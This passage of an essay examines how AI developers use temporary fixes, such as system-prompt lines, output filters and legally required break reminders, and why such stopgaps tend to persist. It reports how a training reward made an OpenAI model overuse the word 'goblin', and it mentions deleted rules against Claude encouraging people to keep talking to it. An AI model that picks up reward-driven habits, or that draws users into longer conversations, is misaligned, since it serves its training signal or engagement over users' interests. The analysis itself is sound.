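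The line about "honestly" returned within five months, in the prompt for a different model. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) lists it among the additions for Fable 5.1, released in September. Breunig (2026) guesses in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that the habit was hard to train out or someone reported it too late. Either way, developers can't assume that a fault they trained out of one model will stay out of the next.

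The same update made a more serious correction, adding a line to Fable 5.1's prompt that forbids Claude to tell people that self-harm works or helps them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, it reported that their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some ways. It had largely dealt with this through the system prompt and was working on a training fix for future models. Anthropic was evidently still relying on the prompt for part of this protection in Fable 5.1, although the new line may address a different fault and so doesn't prove that the training fix failed.

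Such a fix also covers only some users. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these updates do not apply to the Claude API, which other companies use to build products on the model. Those companies have to write their own instructions, whereas retraining would change the model for everyone who uses the new version.

A line can disappear from a prompt without the developer having fixed the fault it addressed. Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentions a tool for ending abusive conversations, but when Willison asked about the tool, the model described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to an unpublished part of its instructions. Anthropic also deleted rules against Claude encouraging people to keep talking to it. Breunig suggests those rules may have ended conversations too abruptly or, in the worst case, reduced use of the product.

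Still, Anthropic did remove most of the hot-fixes, under much better conditions than Google's. Anyone can check in a minute whether Claude miscounts letters, and it would be only mildly embarrassing if the error came back. Each new model also gives Anthropic a reason to rewrite the prompt. Few people missed Google's feature, and Google couldn't risk repeating its mistake.

### Goblins in a coding tool

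In 2026, OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model not to mention goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes in detail how the company traced the fault. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT, mostly in harmless metaphors, had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and it rose again with GPT-5.4.

The main clue was ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. OpenAI then examined the rewards it had used to train that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, rewards tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

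The habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting because training on one kind of answer can affect others. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's answers as training examples, so mentions of goblins in one round could lead to more of them in the next.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed goblins in its responses as soon as they tested it in Codex. The prompt instruction was a stopgap for that model. OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction, so users could check whether the model still needed it.

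The stakes were trivial, but the order of events would be the same for a dangerous habit. A developer can find the cause and fix the training process, and still have to ship a model that has already learned the habit. Unlike Google's block, this stopgap had an obvious end point, the arrival of a model trained without the faulty reward.

### Break reminders in law

Lawmakers can also keep a mitigation in place by requiring it. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT voluntarily in 2025. That October, California enacted SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, meaning those designed to meet people's social needs. Since January 2026, operators have had to remind known minors at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York's law on AI companions requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a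 person.

Users can ignore such reminders, and a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night might never see one if they appear only every three hours. SB 243 also requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. From July 2027, they must send the state annual reports on crisis referrals, but those may provide little evidence of whether break reminders help.

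A legal duty does prevent companies from quietly removing a mitigation. An operator in California can't drop the reminder even if users find it annoying, whereas Anthropic could delete its rules against encouraging further conversation in a single update. The disadvantage is that operators must keep the reminder until legislators change the law, even if research finds that it does nothing. Operators can add something better, so the practical danger is that they treat the reminder as enough.

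### Why stopgaps last

Most stopgaps last without any law to protect them. One reason is that a stopgap removes the symptom that made people want a better solution. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes this in a study of nurses in nine hospitals. A nurse who ran out of clean linen would typically take some from another unit, leaving that unit short. The patient had clean sheets, but nobody who could fix the linen supply heard about the shortage. An output filter can have the same effect in an AI company, because the team that could retrain the model stops receiving complaints.

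Repeated success can also make a known risk seem acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Those shuttles came home safely, and NASA and its contractor gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

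A stopgap's good record is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems. If a stopgap has a 2% chance of failing disastrously in any month, the chance of a year without disaster is 0.98^12, or about 78%. After a year like that, a company might give its retraining budget to another project.

Google seems to have kept its block for nearly the opposite reason, because it still worried about a repeat. It is very hard to show that a rare mistake won't happen again. Mitchell told The New York Times that with billions of users, even a fault that affects one person in a billion will surface. If a test of n cases finds no failures, then at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, Google would need about three billion test cases without an error. Keeping the block requires no such proof, and an employee who removed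 it would get the blame for any mistake.

The most thorough mitigations are harder to use when customers rely on a product. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew Tay, and Meta withdrew Galactica, before other products depended on them. They expect companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers build on it, particularly for sensitive uses. A filter or a prompt edit then becomes more attractive because it leaves the product running.

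Switching to a new model can disrupt customers' work even when the model is better. Breunig describes how "skills", files of instructions that users had written for earlier Claude models, stopped working properly with Fable and Opus 5. A customer with hundreds of these files may prefer the old model with its stopgap to a new model without the fault. Anthropic also maintains older models. Its *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) includes a prompt dated November 9, nine months after that model's release.

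### How a filter changes the budget

Suppose a company's chatbot causes 200 incidents a month, and each costs the company $5,000 in refunds, staff time and legal fees. Retraining would cost $1 million and, to keep things simple, would end the incidents. Since the incidents cost $1 million a month, retraining would pay for itself in one month.

The company installs a filter first because that is quicker. The next month it counts ten incidents, and the monthly loss appears to be $50,000. At that rate, retraining now seems to need 20 months to pay for itself. But the company counts only reported incidents and misses another 30.

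| What the company counts | Incidents per month | Monthly cost | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents before the filter | 200 | $1,000,000 | 1 month |
| Visible incidents after the filter | 10 | $50,000 | 20 months |
| All incidents after the filter | 40 | $200,000 | 5 months |

If the company funds only projects that pay for themselves within a year, relying on the visible figures will lead it to reject the retraining, even though the true figures would justify it. The filter was still worth buying, because it prevents 160 incidents a month, saving $800,000. But the company would be wrong to assume that harm fell as much as reports did.

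Some incidents will probably go unseen after a filter is added. The answers that get through are often well disguised, and an adversarial user who gets forbidden help has no reason to report it. Random checks may miss them too. If the chatbot has a million conversations a month, 40 incidents amount to one in 25,000. A reviewer who reads 10,000 random conversations has a 67% chance of finding none, and would need to read about 75,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing answers that scored just below the filter's threshold would probably take less work, because missed incidents should be more common there.

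The example also assumes that the company pays for every incident. If users bear most of the harm, the company may still not retrain, even with a correct count. Pressure to retrain then has to come from outside, for instance from regulators or lawsuits.

### Expiry dates, owners and removal tests

A company could set a review date for every stopgap, when a senior manager would either approve the replacement or renew the stopgap and record why. Google's promise of "longer-term fixes" didn't require anyone to report back by a particular date. The stopgap would stay in place until the manager decided, which is safer than having it expire automatically, because users would lose their protection if the replacement were late.

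An event is often a better expiry condition for a temporary mitigation than a date. The statement about Trump's presidency was needed only until the first model with recent enough knowledge. The goblin instruction would expire with the first Codex model trained without the faulty reward. For most prompt corrections, the next model release is a sensible time to check whether they are still needed, since the developer has to test the new model anyway.

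Someone has to carry out the check. O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving incident response one clear owner, possibly a security operations center, the team that monitors a company's systems around the clock. This should help with containment. It is less certain to help with the remedy, because a security team that can install a filter in an hour may have no authority to order a training run. The owner of a stopgap needs a say in the training budget, or at least direct access to someone who has one. The job should also be assigned to a position rather than a particular person, since people leave, as Mitchell had left Google by the time of the 2023 test.

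A removal test most directly addresses the fear of removing a stopgap. The developer switches the stopgap off in a private copy of the product, then replays the original incidents and new variations on them. Breunig's question about "strawberry" was a very small test of this kind. If the private copy does well, the developer can run it alongside the public system without showing users its answers. Google could have let its software label gorillas internally for a year and counted how often it applied the label to a person.

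For a mild fault, the last step would be to remove the stopgap for a small share of users and compare them with the rest. That would be irresponsible for something like self-harm, where the developer should keep to private tests. It should also bring in outside testers, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend before any model returns to service. Publishing the results would help outsiders tell whether Anthropic deleted its rules on encouraging conversation because Claude no longer needed them.

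Removal tests have the same 3/n limit, so they can show that a common fault has gone but can't rule out a very rare one. After a good test, Google might sensibly have kept the block in Photos while publishing evidence that the underlying recognition had improved. O'Brien and colleagues leave open what a company should do about a risk it doesn't expect to resolve for a long time. At a minimum, the company could stop calling the measure temporary and maintain and test it as a permanent one.

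### When to keep a stopgap

Sometimes a developer should keep the stopgap even after deploying the better measure. Suppose the company in the example retrains its model, but the retraining works less well than hoped and ten incidents a month would still occur without the filter. If the filter still catches 80% of them, it prevents eight incidents and saves $40,000 a month. The company should keep it if the computing costs and false refusals come to $15,000 a month, and drop it if they come to $60,000.

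The 80% figure may be optimistic, because the incidents that remain after retraining could also be the hardest for a filter to catch. All layered safeguards share this problem. If the filter catches only 20% of the remaining incidents, it saves $10,000, which is less than the $15,000 it costs.

A second measure that takes little effort to keep also helps if the behavior returns. Mentions of goblins became rarer after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, then increased again with GPT-5.5. Claude's responses on self-harm got worse in some respects with a more capable model. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes using the system prompt and training together for such conversations, and deleting a sentence about self-harm from the prompt to save a few words would make little sense.

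But old instructions can cause problems that are easy to overlook. Fable 5's prompt discouraged bullet points so firmly that, in Breunig's view, the model packed bulleted lists into dense paragraphs. Fable 5.1's prompt relaxed the rule. Newer models may also follow an old correction too literally, or no longer have the fault it corrects. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* advises developers who move to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the model is more concise by default.

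Corrections also accumulate. By mid-2025, Claude's full system prompt was about 23,000 tokens long, more than 11% of the model's context window. Most of it described tools and features, and each correction took up very little space. But if a developer never deletes old corrections, eventually nobody will know which lines of the prompt still matter.
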